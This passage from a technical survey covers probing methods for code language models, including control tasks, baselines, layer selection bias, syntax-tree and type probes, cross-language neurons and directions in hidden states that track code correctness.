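Their control is also weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. Gorgone and Carcassi draw a new random label for each example, and no probe can predict such labels on new examples. Control accuracy therefore stays near chance, and selectivity is just accuracy minus 12.5, which doesn't show whether the probe has memorised words. They consider this acceptable because their programs use random names and constants, which leaves little to memorise. That seems reasonable for their data, but it wouldn't be for ordinary code,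 where names like `count` and `items` recur constantly.

*Probing Classifiers* notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence. The same is true of a whole program, which seldom appears twice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by shuffling labels within groups. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between hidden states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC (the same measure as Klassert's AUROC) for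 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For code, a researcher could shuffle pass and fail labels among problems of the same difficulty.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for always giving a word the same label, when in the real task a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a different kind of problem from the real one. The same difficulty arises in code, where a name can have two roles, as `y` does in the example function. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide to how much a probe could memorise, and subtracting it from a score doesn't show how much the probe did memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden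 states. This number is higher if the probe needs a complicated rule or many examples to reach its accuracy.

### Simple baselines

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. Karmakar and Robbes note that this baseline was right 90% of the time in another group's test of whether a variable had been declared, so a probe accuracy of 92% would have meant little. They balanced the classes in their own datasets to avoid the problem.

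A probe trained on plain token embeddings (layer 0) shows how well the token alone predicts a label. For example, `return` almost determines its own syntax-tree label, but `y` does not. When the probe uses a last token that is the same in every prompt, its layer-0 embedding is also the same, so it can't distinguish between programs. Counts of the tokens in each program can serve as the baseline instead.

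An untrained model is another useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, so the two probes probably reached similar accuracy in different ways. The small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

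### Splitting the data and choosing the layer

Studies of code often include several versions of one program, with renamed variables, small edits or repeated attempts at the same problem. These must all go into the same split, as Klassert's ten answers to each problem did. If each program has ten versions and a script randomly assigns 80% of the versions to training, the chance that the other nine versions of a test program land in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. A variant of the control task can detect this leak between the training and test sets. It gives each program a random label, shared by all its versions, and checks whether the probe predicts that label on the test set. With a proper split, the probe can't do better than chance.

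Choosing a layer by its test score also leaks test data. If a researcher tests a probe at 37 layers and reports the highest test score, part of that score is luck, because choosing the highest score favours layers that happened to do well on those examples. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect when choosing a classifier's settings. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random numbers each, with no real difference between the two classes. They then tuned a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to minimise cross-validation error. In 38% of the datasets, the lowest error was under 30%, although the classifiers did no better than chance on new data.

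The bias grows with the number of options. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, shuffled the labels in gene data from cancer studies and then tried 124 classifiers. The best classifier's median error was 31% on the colon cancer data and 41% on the prostate cancer data. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a sweep over layers gives fewer independent chances of a low error by luck than 124 classifiers. But a study that also varies the token, the scaling and the type of probe soon has hundreds of combinations.

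Varma and Simon also showed that nested cross-validation removes nearly all of this bias. An inner loop chooses the layer and other settings using only training data, and an outer loop tests them on examples that were not used to choose them.

### A worked example: predicting correctness before the code exists

Di Cicco tested whether the hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 can be used to predict, before the model writes any code, whether its solution will be correct. The model attempted 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and its first attempt passed the tests on 178 and failed on 266. For each problem, Di Cicco saved the hidden state at the last prompt token from each of the last eight layers (29 to 36). Each problem supplies only one example, so no problem can appear in both the training and the test data.

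The probe has three steps. The first standardises the 2,560 entries. The second applies PCA and keeps enough components to cover 95% of the variance, although this can discard a direction that matters for the label. The third is a linear probe with two classes, also known as logistic regression. All the steps use only training data, and the whole procedure looks like this:

```
repeat 50 times:
    split the problems: 80% outer_train, 20% outer_test
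    for each layer in 29..36 and each penalty setting C:
        score[layer, C] = mean AUC of 5-fold
                          cross-validation in outer_train
    best = the layer and C with the highest score
    refit scaling, PCA and probe on outer_train with best
    record the AUC on outer_test
```

AUC is the share of pass-fail pairs in which the probe gives the pass the higher score, with ties counting half. One test split contains about 36 passes and 53 failures, which makes 1,908 pairs. An AUC of 0.881 means the probe orders about 1,680 of them correctly. AUC suits this dataset better than accuracy because always predicting "fail" would be right 60% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5.

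| Input to the probe | Mean AUC on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.881 ± 0.008 |
| Hidden states, prompt length regressed out | 0.842 ± 0.010 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 ± 0.014 |

The last row shows that prompt length predicts failure to some extent, so the probe might partly be measuring length. Di Cicco dealt with this by regression. For each entry j of the hidden state, the training data determine the line that best predicts it from the number of prompt tokens, and the probe receives only what is left over:

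r_j = h_j − (α_j + β_j · length)

Di Cicco refits α_j and β_j for each split, using only the training problems. A brain-imaging study, *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, compared this approach with fitting the regression once on all the data. Refitting it for each split gave scores closer to those on new data.

Removing length lowers the probe's score by 0.039, which leaves it 0.185 above the length baseline. The regression removes only linear effects, so an entry that depends on the square of the length would still carry some information about length. That information can't explain much of the result, though. Di Cicco also trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a small neural network on length alone, and none scored above 0.657.

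Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. LiveCodeBench has easy, medium and hard problems, and if a model's hidden states encode how hard a problem looks, they will predict failure. Di Cicco adjusted for length but not for difficulty, so the probe may be detecting hard problems in general rather than anything specific to the solution the model is about to write. The margins of error describe how much the average varies over 50 splits of the same 444 problems, and the uncertainty for a new set of problems would be larger. The study also covers only one model.

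Cross-validated AUC was between 0.873 and 0.878 at all eight layers tested, so the choice of layer made little difference within that range. The inner loop selected layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The most frequent choice of C was 0.001, the strongest penalty Di Cicco tried, as one might expect with so few examples and so many dimensions.

### When the shortcut and the label coincide

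Regression can't separate a shortcut from the label when the two always coincide. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a UMAP plot showed three clean clusters. But each benchmark also had its own style and subject matter. After the researchers regressed out the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

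The regression doesn't support Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the whole separation. Each type of reasoning has its own benchmark, so removing the benchmark's linear effect removes every difference between the average hidden states of the three types, including any real difference in reasoning. Accuracy would have dropped to chance whether or not the hidden states reflected reasoning. The experiment does establish that data collected this way can't be used to tell whether format explains the whole separation, however high the probe's accuracy.

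It also shows a limit of selectivity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the hidden states encode the property, but a probe that recognises benchmarks would also be highly selective, because random labels remove the link to the benchmark too. In code research, the same problem arises when correct programs come from one source and buggy ones from another. It has to be fixed in the data, for example by spreading the combinations of input and output types evenly, as Gorgone and Carcassi's generator did.

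### The last layer is often not the best one

Many applications take hidden states from the last layer by default. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. The researchers suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the model's training task, such as predicting the next token.

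Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer favours the middle layers, for the reason Varma and Simon's experiment illustrates, but luck is unlikely to produce gains as large as 16 points in the same region of different models. The cause of the gains is less certain. Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to next-step prediction, because four vision transformers kept improving up to their final layers, while a fifth, trained to predict the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle. But they also report that intermediate layers did better in every language architecture they tested, including BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words.

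None of the 32 tasks was about code, but the result is relevant to Di Cicco's decision to record only the upper layers. Di Cicco based that decision on Alain and Bengio's finding that separability rises with depth in image classifiers. Alain and Bengio attribute the rise to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. A language model's training doesn't force its last layer to separate problems it will solve from problems it won't. The inner loop most often chose layers 29 and 30, the two earliest that Di Cicco recorded, so the true peak may be in an earlier layer.

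## Reading layer curves for syntax, identifiers and types

A layer curve plots a probe's score against depth. Among published curves for code models, some peak at the first layer, some about halfway through and some at the end, and one dips in the middle. To interpret a curve, a reader needs to know what the probe predicted and what it could have scored without context.

### Peaks, plateaus and late falls

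The height of a curve means little without its baselines. If a probe for syntax-tree labels scores 85% at layer 0 and 90% at layer 5, context added five points.

The peak is the layer where this kind of probe can most easily read the property. Its exact position is often uncertain, because every layer has a separate probe with its own error. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) trained probes on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and the irregular variation between layers shrank as the data grew. In a small study, two peaks one layer apart are probably indistinguishable.

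A layer curve should plateau if one block writes a property into the residual stream and later blocks leave it there. The rise before the plateau is better evidence of where the model computed the property. If the curve falls in late layers, later blocks may have cancelled the information, or added so much else that a linear probe can no longer pick it out. A simple rotation of the vectors can't cause the fall, because researchers train a new probe at each layer and its weights would rotate too.

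Comparisons between models should use relative depth. Layer 6 is halfway through CodeBERT but is the last layer of CodeBERTa, a smaller code model.

### The early studies

In the first study by Karmakar and Robbes, the best code model was only slightly better than BERT at naming a token's syntax-tree node (92.6% against 89.9%) and predicting cyclomatic complexity (46.7% against 42.7%). The gap was larger for detecting misspelled types (97.2% against 86.9%). On that task, GraphCodeBERT, a version of CodeBERT that also learned from data flow (how values pass between variables), did better with 100 training examples than BERT did with 10,000. No layer was best for all of the study's four tasks.

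Their larger study, *INSPECT*, had 15 tasks, enough to compare where different properties peak. The table shows seven of them, with accuracies in per cent and the rough position of each peak across all models.

| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | First layer |
| Is a type name misspelled? | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 | First half |
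| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | Early to middle |
| Number of loops, branches and similar structures | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 | Early to middle |
| Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 | Middle |
| Are two neighbouring tokens swapped? | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | Late |
| Has another identifier replaced the right one? | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 | Late |

The keyword task used different words for training and testing. A probe might train on `int` and `double` and then classify `float`, so memorising individual tokens wouldn't help. The first-layer peak suggests that the vectors group such words by category with very little context. The counting tasks were much harder. The probes could often identify methods with no loops or branches, but not the number in other methods. Three of the eight code models did worse than BERT overall, so the evidence that those three had code-specific knowledge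 was weak.

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, designed eight other tasks, each with its own simple baseline. One tests variable scope. If a Java program declares `y` inside an `if` block and prints it after the block closes, the compiler reports an error, and the probe has to predict that error from the vector at the printed `y`. Another task replaces every occurrence of a variable's name with `var`, and the probe has to choose the original from 15 common names. The researchers picked the best layer on one fold of the data and averaged the score over the other three, so that a layer that did well by chance on the first fold would not inflate the result.

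Probes usually worked best on layers 4 to 10, but variable names were easiest to predict from the last layers. Troshin and Chirkova attribute this to the models' training, in which the last layer has to fill in masked tokens. A linear probe recovered the properties about as well as a three-layer MLP. Hiding punctuation lowered the scores on almost all tasks, while hiding keywords had little effect. Brackets and semicolons mark much of a program's structure, so the drop is some evidence that the probes used structure.

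In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a neater order, with lexical properties in the lower layers, syntactic ones in the middle, structural ones higher up and semantic ones spread over the whole model. In *INSPECT*, however, structural properties such as complexity peaked before the middle or near it. The order depends partly on how each study defined its categories. For Shi and colleagues, the syntactic task was to decide whether a program matched a syntax tree with its names and values removed, while for Karmakar and Robbes it was to name a single token's node.

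Knowing which layers hold general properties can still be useful. Shi and colleagues found that training a model further on a specific task substantially changed only the top two layers. They then froze the embeddings and up to five of the 12 layers above them, which cut the number of trained parameters by 30% to 65% and generally improved performance by 1% to 4%.

### Recovering a whole syntax tree

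All these tasks test isolated facts about a program. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the hidden states at one layer contain enough information to rebuild the entire syntax tree.

Their method first turns the tree into numbers and labels that a probe can predict. It converts the tree into a binary one, in which every inner node has two children, by adding empty nodes (∅) where a node has more than two. It then records, for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the label and height of the lowest node that contains both. For `return x + y`, this gives:

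| Neighbouring tokens | Lowest shared node | Height |
|---|---|---|
| `return` and `x` | return_statement | 3 |
| `x` and `+` | binary_operator | 2 |
| `+` and `y` | ∅ | 1 |

These values are enough to rebuild the tree. The largest height marks the first cut, between `return` and `x + y`. The next largest separates `x` from `+ y`, and the last separates `+` from `y`. Removing the empty node reattaches `x`, `+` and `y` to the same operator node. Only the order of the heights matters, so 30, 7 and 2 would give the same tree. A third list holds labels for nodes that contain a single token, such as a `break` statement.

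The probe predicts all of this from a small part of each hidden state. In the main experiments, a learned matrix B projects the 768 numbers of a hidden state onto 128, and the predicted height between tokens i−1 and i is their squared distance after projection:

d(i) = ‖B h(l, i−1) − B h(l, i)‖²

To label a shared node, the probe takes the difference between the two projected vectors and chooses the label whose learned vector has the largest dot product with it. For single-token labels, it does the same with the token's own projected vector. Training penalises heights in the wrong order and low probabilities for the correct labels. A further penalty pushes the rows of B to have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, which makes B an orthogonal projection. B can therefore select directions but can't stretch some more than others. At this size, B has 98,304 weights.

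Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 programs in each of three languages and tested it on 4,000. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token are all right. The F1 score combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe found. The two baselines are CodeBERT's token embeddings alone and the same embeddings followed by 12 layers with random weights. The best layer is in brackets.

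| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings alone | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Random layers | 0.37 (10) | 0.36 (11) | 0.47 (11) |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.81 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 (4) | 0.72 (4) | 0.82 (5) |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 (7) | 0.67 (6) | 0.78 (8) |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 (5) | 0.66 (8) | 0.77 (5) |

The large gap to both baselines shows that the probe relies on something the models learned in training. But RoBERTa, which learned from English text, achieves about four fifths of CodeBERT's improvement over random layers in Python, so much of what the probe uses may be general information about how tokens group together.

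The study concludes that all the models encode the tree mainly in their middle layers. That fits the 12-layer models, whose peaks are between a third and two thirds of the way through. CodeBERTa has six layers, so its peaks at layers 4 and 5 are 67% and 83% of the way through.

To find the size of the syntactic subspace, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 8 to 512 in powers of two. The probe performed best with 64 to 128 dimensions, about 8% to 17% of the full space. Using too few dimensions loses information. With all 768, an orthogonal B would only rotate the space and leave every distance unchanged, so the predicted heights would also reflect information in the vectors that is unrelated to syntax. The decline in performance at larger sizes therefore comes partly from the constraint on B. A matrix that could shrink irrelevant directions might not show this decline, so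 64 to 128 is the best size for this probe but may not be the number of dimensions in which the model stores syntax.

### Types in Java and Python

A syntax tree doesn't give the type of a variable `x` in unannotated Python. Gorgone and Carcassi tested whether hidden states do, using their three sets of 90,000 examples: Java, annotated Python and unannotated Python. They probed every layer of the 24-layer, 1.1-billion-parameter SantaCoder and the 32-layer Code Llama.

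Each program defines two functions, `f_a` and `f_b`, that accept different types, and then calls one of them with part of its name missing. In one example, `f_a` adds 1 to its input and `f_b` returns the length of a list. The incomplete call has the argument `n = 30328`, which is an integer, so only `f_a` fits. Three probes take the vector at the gap as input. The first predicts the function, the second the argument's type and the third the type of the result. The type probes choose among eight types (strings, booleans, integers, floats and lists of each).

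The table shows selectivity for the type probes, and adding 12.5 gives the approximate accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training set | Argument: Java | Annotated Python | Plain Python | Result: Java | Annotated Python | Plain Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, Java | 87 | 77 | 73 | 91 | 45 | 4 |
| Code Llama, annotated Python | 61 | 86 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 20 |
| Code Llama, plain Python | 47 | 83 | 84 | 45 | 74 | 44 |
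| SantaCoder, Java | 87 | 68 | 64 | 83 | 70 | 15 |
| SantaCoder, annotated Python | 48 | 86 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 17 |
| SantaCoder, plain Python | 73 | 86 | 85 | 53 | 54 | 40 |

Probes for argument types transfer well between languages. A probe trained on SantaCoder's vectors for plain Python reaches 73 on Java, although its training data contained no Java programs or type annotations. The names and constants differ between the sets, so the probe can't be matching those. Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that the models' representations of types are partly shared between the two languages.

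Transfer is much more lopsided for result types. With Code Llama, a probe trained on plain Python reaches 45 on Java, or about 57% accuracy, while one trained on Java reaches only 4 on plain Python, or about 16%. This is probably because Java code declares the result type a few tokens before the gap, as in `int y = f_…(n)`. A Java-trained probe can learn to rely on that declaration, which is missing in plain Python.

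The scores within plain Python are therefore the better test of whether a model works out the result type, and they are only 44 and 40. A probe that could read both functions' return types but had to guess which one applied would be right at least half the time, for a selectivity of about 37.5. The function probe supports this explanation of the scores, since its selectivity when trained and tested on plain Python is only 12 for Code Llama and 4 for SantaCoder, out of a possible 50. These results are only weak evidence that either model infers the result type of a call when the code doesn't state it.

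Gorgone and Carcassi place the peaks in the middle-to-late layers. In their main results, the peaks lie at layers 11 to 13 of 24 in SantaCoder and 13 to 18 of 32 in Code Llama, so most are close to the middle. Probes trained on plain Python lose accuracy in the late layers, while those trained on Java or annotated Python stay fairly stable there if the variable names are neutral.

Misleading names lower the scores, especially across languages. Code Llama's Java-trained argument probe falls from 87 to 74 on Java but from 77 to 36 on annotated Python. SantaCoder's plain Python probe is more robust, falling only from 85 to 76 on its own language. In both models, misleading names lower the scores in the late layers even where the code states the types. Strings remain fairly easy to identify, but the probes confuse integers with floats. They also confuse different kinds of list, often identifying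 a variable as a list but not what it contains.

### Do code models miss some relations?

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) argue that code models encode relations among keywords and symbols, and among identifiers, but not between the two groups. For example, a model would not represent how an `if` relates to the variable it tests.

Anand and colleagues draw part of their evidence from attention. They compared attention links with the syntax tree, counting weights above 0.05. Earlier work had used a threshold of 0.3, which excludes more than 99.5% of weights. The best attention head in each layer covered at most about 40% of the syntactic relations, and links between keywords and identifiers were largely missing. But a relation that the best head misses could appear in another head, and information can reach a token indirectly over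 several layers.

For hidden states, the researchers used DirectProbe on 3,000 Python programs. DirectProbe groups pairs of vectors into clusters that share a label, then checks whether new pairs fall into the right clusters, all without training a classifier. One task is to predict the distance, from 2 to 6, between a keyword and an identifier in the tree. The distance from `if` to `a` is 2 in `if a:` but 3 in `if a == b:`, so it reflects the form of the condition.

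At the last layer, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy ranged from 79% for distance 2 to 49% for distance 6 and averaged 61%. Guessing without the vectors would average 20%. Some of this accuracy could come from recognising the keyword, but a model that encoded none of the relations would be unlikely to score this high. The 3.7-billion-parameter CodeGen also averaged 61%, although Anand and colleagues conclude that larger models encode less.

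Both studies tested GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement with Hernández López and colleagues. But the studies probed different properties. AST-Probe needs only the relations between neighbouring tokens, whereas a keyword and an identifier may be far apart. A probe can get most of a tree right and still make many errors on particular long-range relations.

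The methods also differ. Anand and colleagues' main results come from the last layer, whereas the tree probe peaked well before it. They also compare full vectors, without learning a projection that filters out information irrelevant to syntax. The tree probe did badly when it used nearly all dimensions, so part of the missing information may be present but hidden among stronger signals. The evidence supports the narrower claim that relations between keywords and identifiers are hard to recover from full last-layer vectors, particularly at larger distances. Anand and colleagues did not study types.

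They also argue that earlier studies were wrong to use linear probes, because DirectProbe needed more clusters than there were labels. But their own results are mixed. For distances between keywords and identifiers, DirectProbe needed exactly five clusters for the five labels in four of the eight models, which indicates linear encoding by their criterion.

Depending on the probing task, a layer curve can have a trough instead of a peak. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* trained linear probes to name each token's syntax-tree node in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then rose again. The paper concludes that the middle layers represent syntax more abstractly. A simpler explanation is that the probe does well wherever the token is easiest to recognise. Recognising the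 token isn't enough for AST-Probe's task, where the embeddings baseline scores only 0.36 in Python. The two curves are therefore compatible, although architecture may also contribute to the difference, since AST-Probe was tested on encoders and Llama and Qwen are decoders. A control task with one random label per token would show how much of the U shape comes from token identity.

### Where programming languages share layers

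Transfer between Java and Python suggests that some layers represent different languages in similar ways. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for such layers in Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 581 code snippets, each in seven languages. At every layer, they counted how often a snippet's vector was closer to its translation's vector than to any other snippet's.

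This alignment rose through most of the model and reached about 0.9 on average just before the final layer. C# aligned best with the other languages overall, while JavaScript was the best match for Python and PHP. However, the different versions of a program used the same variable names, which may partly explain why their vectors match. The study by Gorgone and Carcassi is a stricter test because it uses random names, but it only covers types.

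Kargaran and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier layer to see which tokens it would predict. When the models translated code between languages, keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15, the probabilities of English words and of keywords from several languages rose sharply, and the correct next token became more probable than these in later layers. For example, when Code Llama translated a Java loop into Rust, its middle layers gave words such as `range` and `until`, which aren't keywords in either language. The near-zero probabilities in the first half don't prove that those layers lack the information, because the unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer's vectors.

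*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* puts the shared region of Llama 3.1 8B earlier, at layers 8 to 15 of 32, and that of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at layers 31 to 43. In these layers, which the study calls "concept layers", a program's vector, averaged over all its tokens, changed least when its variables were renamed or when the same algorithm appeared in another language. But high similarity between matching programs is informative only if unrelated programs are less similar. The average includes the first token, whose very long vector can make all programs look alike in the middle layers. Kargaran and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares each match with all the non-matches. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree about the same Llama model.

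Individual neurons can also be specific to a language. Kargaran and colleagues found that neurons active mainly for one or two languages were mostly in the lowest layers, with a smaller group at layers 18 to 22. Neurons exclusive to one language were mostly in the top three layers, where the model has to produce that language's tokens. They had trouble finding neurons specific to C# or Java, which resemble several other languages.

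Switching neurons off tests whether a model relies on them. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* switched off a set of "Python" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by the same activity measure, and JavaScript performance fell by 36% while Python fell by only 8%. This casts some doubt on the layer positions above. The study then chose neurons by multiplying their activity by their effect on the model's error. Switching off 315 Go neurons cut the share of Go problems solved from 34.8% to 4.3%, while Python fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Llama's Python neurons were less specific, and switching them off also cut JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen, switching off the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript, so how languages share neurons depends on the model.

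Different models may process syntax at different depths. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared prompts that used 57 Rust and 58 Python constructs with prompts in which the same keywords appeared only in strings, comments or names. For each construct, Wilam measured the share of active neurons that responded to the construct but not to the bare keyword. In both languages, this share peaked at about layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The two models' rankings of constructs by this share were largely similar, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.

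Wilam measured the output of the feed-forward networks, so these peaks reflect what each layer adds and aren't directly comparable with probes of the residual stream. They also depend on a fixed threshold, since a neuron counts as active if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. For six Python keywords examined layer by layer, DeepSeek had almost no active neurons before layers 10 to 12, while nearly all of Qwen's neurons were active in the late layers. DeepSeek's early peak may therefore rest on very few neurons. Setting the threshold relative to each layer's typical activity would show whether the gap between the models remains.

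## Testing whether hidden states show that code is correct

A parser can label a token's role from the program alone, but whether a program is correct also depends on the task it is meant to solve. A hidden state that encodes correctness must therefore reflect how well the program fits the task. Researchers usually look for this information along a single direction in the space of hidden states, with correct programs towards one end and incorrect ones towards the other.

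### Two ways to build a correctness direction

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) starts from pairs of programs for the same task, one that passes the tests and one that fails. In one example, the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and the wrong program loops over the odd positions instead. Code Llama gave the wrong program a higher probability than the right one, so ranking the two by probability would have selected the wrong one.

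A direction v is a vector with as many entries as the hidden state. The score of a new program x is the projection of its hidden state onto v:

score(x) = h(l, x) · v / ‖v‖

The simpler way to find v is the mean difference:

v = mean(h of correct programs) − mean(h of wrong programs)

Ribeiro and Devanbu used PCA instead. They subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, centred these differences by subtracting their mean, and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. PCA doesn't determine which end of that direction means "correct", so they used labelled examples to choose the sign.

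The order of subtraction affects what centring removes. If every difference is correct minus wrong, centring removes the average difference, which the mean-difference method keeps. If the order varies at random, the shared difference changes sign between pairs and remains after centring as variance.

PCA can miss a weak correctness signal entirely, while the mean difference mixes that signal with anything else that consistently separates correct from incorrect programs. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, one for correctness and one for program length. In every pair, the correct program is 1 higher on the first entry, while the difference in length ranges from −5 to 5 and averages zero. PCA's main direction is the length entry, because it varies more. The mean difference is (1, 0), which isolates correctness. But if correct programs are always 3 units shorter, the mean difference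 is (1, −3), which mostly measures length.

Ribeiro and Devanbu ranked programs more accurately with PCA than with the model's own probabilities or stated confidence. They also used the direction found by PCA to choose among repeated attempts at HumanEval problems. This improved the success rate over a single attempt by an average of 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a ranker trained for the purpose.

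### One signal, 576 configurations

Those results came from one way of building the direction. Ribeiro and colleagues varied seven choices in their 2026 study:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Method | Mean difference, PCA |
| Read-out position | Last token, average over the response |
| Prompt for fitting | Neutral, concept, function |
| Prompt for testing | Neutral, concept |
| Fitting data | The test benchmark itself, MBPP+, synthetic tasks |
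| Test benchmark | HumanEval, BigCodeBench |
| Model | Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Code Llama 7B, OpenCoder 8B |

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations. The neutral prompt contains only the task and the program. The concept prompt also asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code. The function prompt tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation. Because this reveals the label, the researchers used the function prompt only for fitting.

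For each configuration, they fitted a direction at every layer on one set of tasks, chose the best layer on a second set and tested that layer's direction on a third. Each test task has four candidate programs, one of them correct, and the direction succeeds if the correct one gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy on BigCodeBench.

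| Configuration | Mistral | Qwen | Code Llama | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier setup: PCA, last token, neutral prompt for fitting, concept prompt for testing | 42.7 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Mean difference, averaged tokens, neutral prompts | 73.5 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| The same, fitted on synthetic tasks | 24.6 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 28.4 |

The earlier setup greatly understated how much these models' hidden states reveal about correctness on BigCodeBench. But the better setup doesn't carry over to HumanEval, where a mean-difference direction with neutral prompts scores 65% to 75% from the last token and only 50% to 64% from the average. On BigCodeBench, switching to the last token lowers the score to between 48% and 54%.

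An analysis of variance divides the variation in accuracy among the individual choices and their combinations. For directions fitted on the test benchmark's own tasks, the benchmark explains less than 1% of the variance by itself, but about 47% when its interactions with other choices are included. The read-out position also explains less than 1% by itself, because its effects on the two benchmarks are opposite and cancel out. In combination with the benchmark, it explains 12%. The construction method was the only choice for which the same option worked better on both benchmarks, with the mean difference generally outperforming PCA.

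Fitting on other data lowers accuracy much more on BigCodeBench than on HumanEval. Averaged over the other choices, accuracy on BigCodeBench falls from 52% to 35% with MBPP+, another set of short Python problems, and to 22% with synthetic tasks. On HumanEval, it falls from 50% to 43% with MBPP+ and to 42% with synthetic tasks.

With concept prompts, averaged tokens and synthetic fitting data, the mean-difference direction identifies the correct BigCodeBench program only about 13% of the time in three of the four models, which is far worse than a random direction should do. A score this low probably means that the direction tracks a property that accompanies correct programs in the synthetic set and wrong ones in BigCodeBench. The property could be length or coding style, but the study doesn't identify it.

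### Pairs that differ only in the bug

If incidental differences between paired programs distort the direction, pairs without those differences should give a better one. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made small edits to correct programs and kept the versions that failed the tests, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. In a second variant, they added failing programs that a larger Qwen model had rewritten, for example by renaming variables. They kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original.

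The directions fitted on these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. When choosing among the benchmarks' own candidates, they were less accurate than mean-difference directions fitted on ordinary pairs, with 19.6% compared with 56.7% on BigCodeBench and 47.6% compared with 52.8% on HumanEval. Adding the rewritten programs changed these results by less than one point.

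Part of the BigCodeBench drop comes from the choice of layer. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench tasks instead of the edited pairs raises accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. But the best layer reaches only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary pairs, so the direction itself is also worse.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of it is a different task from judging an independent attempt. One possible reason is that the edits that damage a program often produce code that nobody would write. The direction may then measure how odd a program looks, which helps little when the wrong candidates are natural-looking code written by a model. This wouldn't explain why the loss on HumanEval is so small.

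### Changing the benchmark or the programming language

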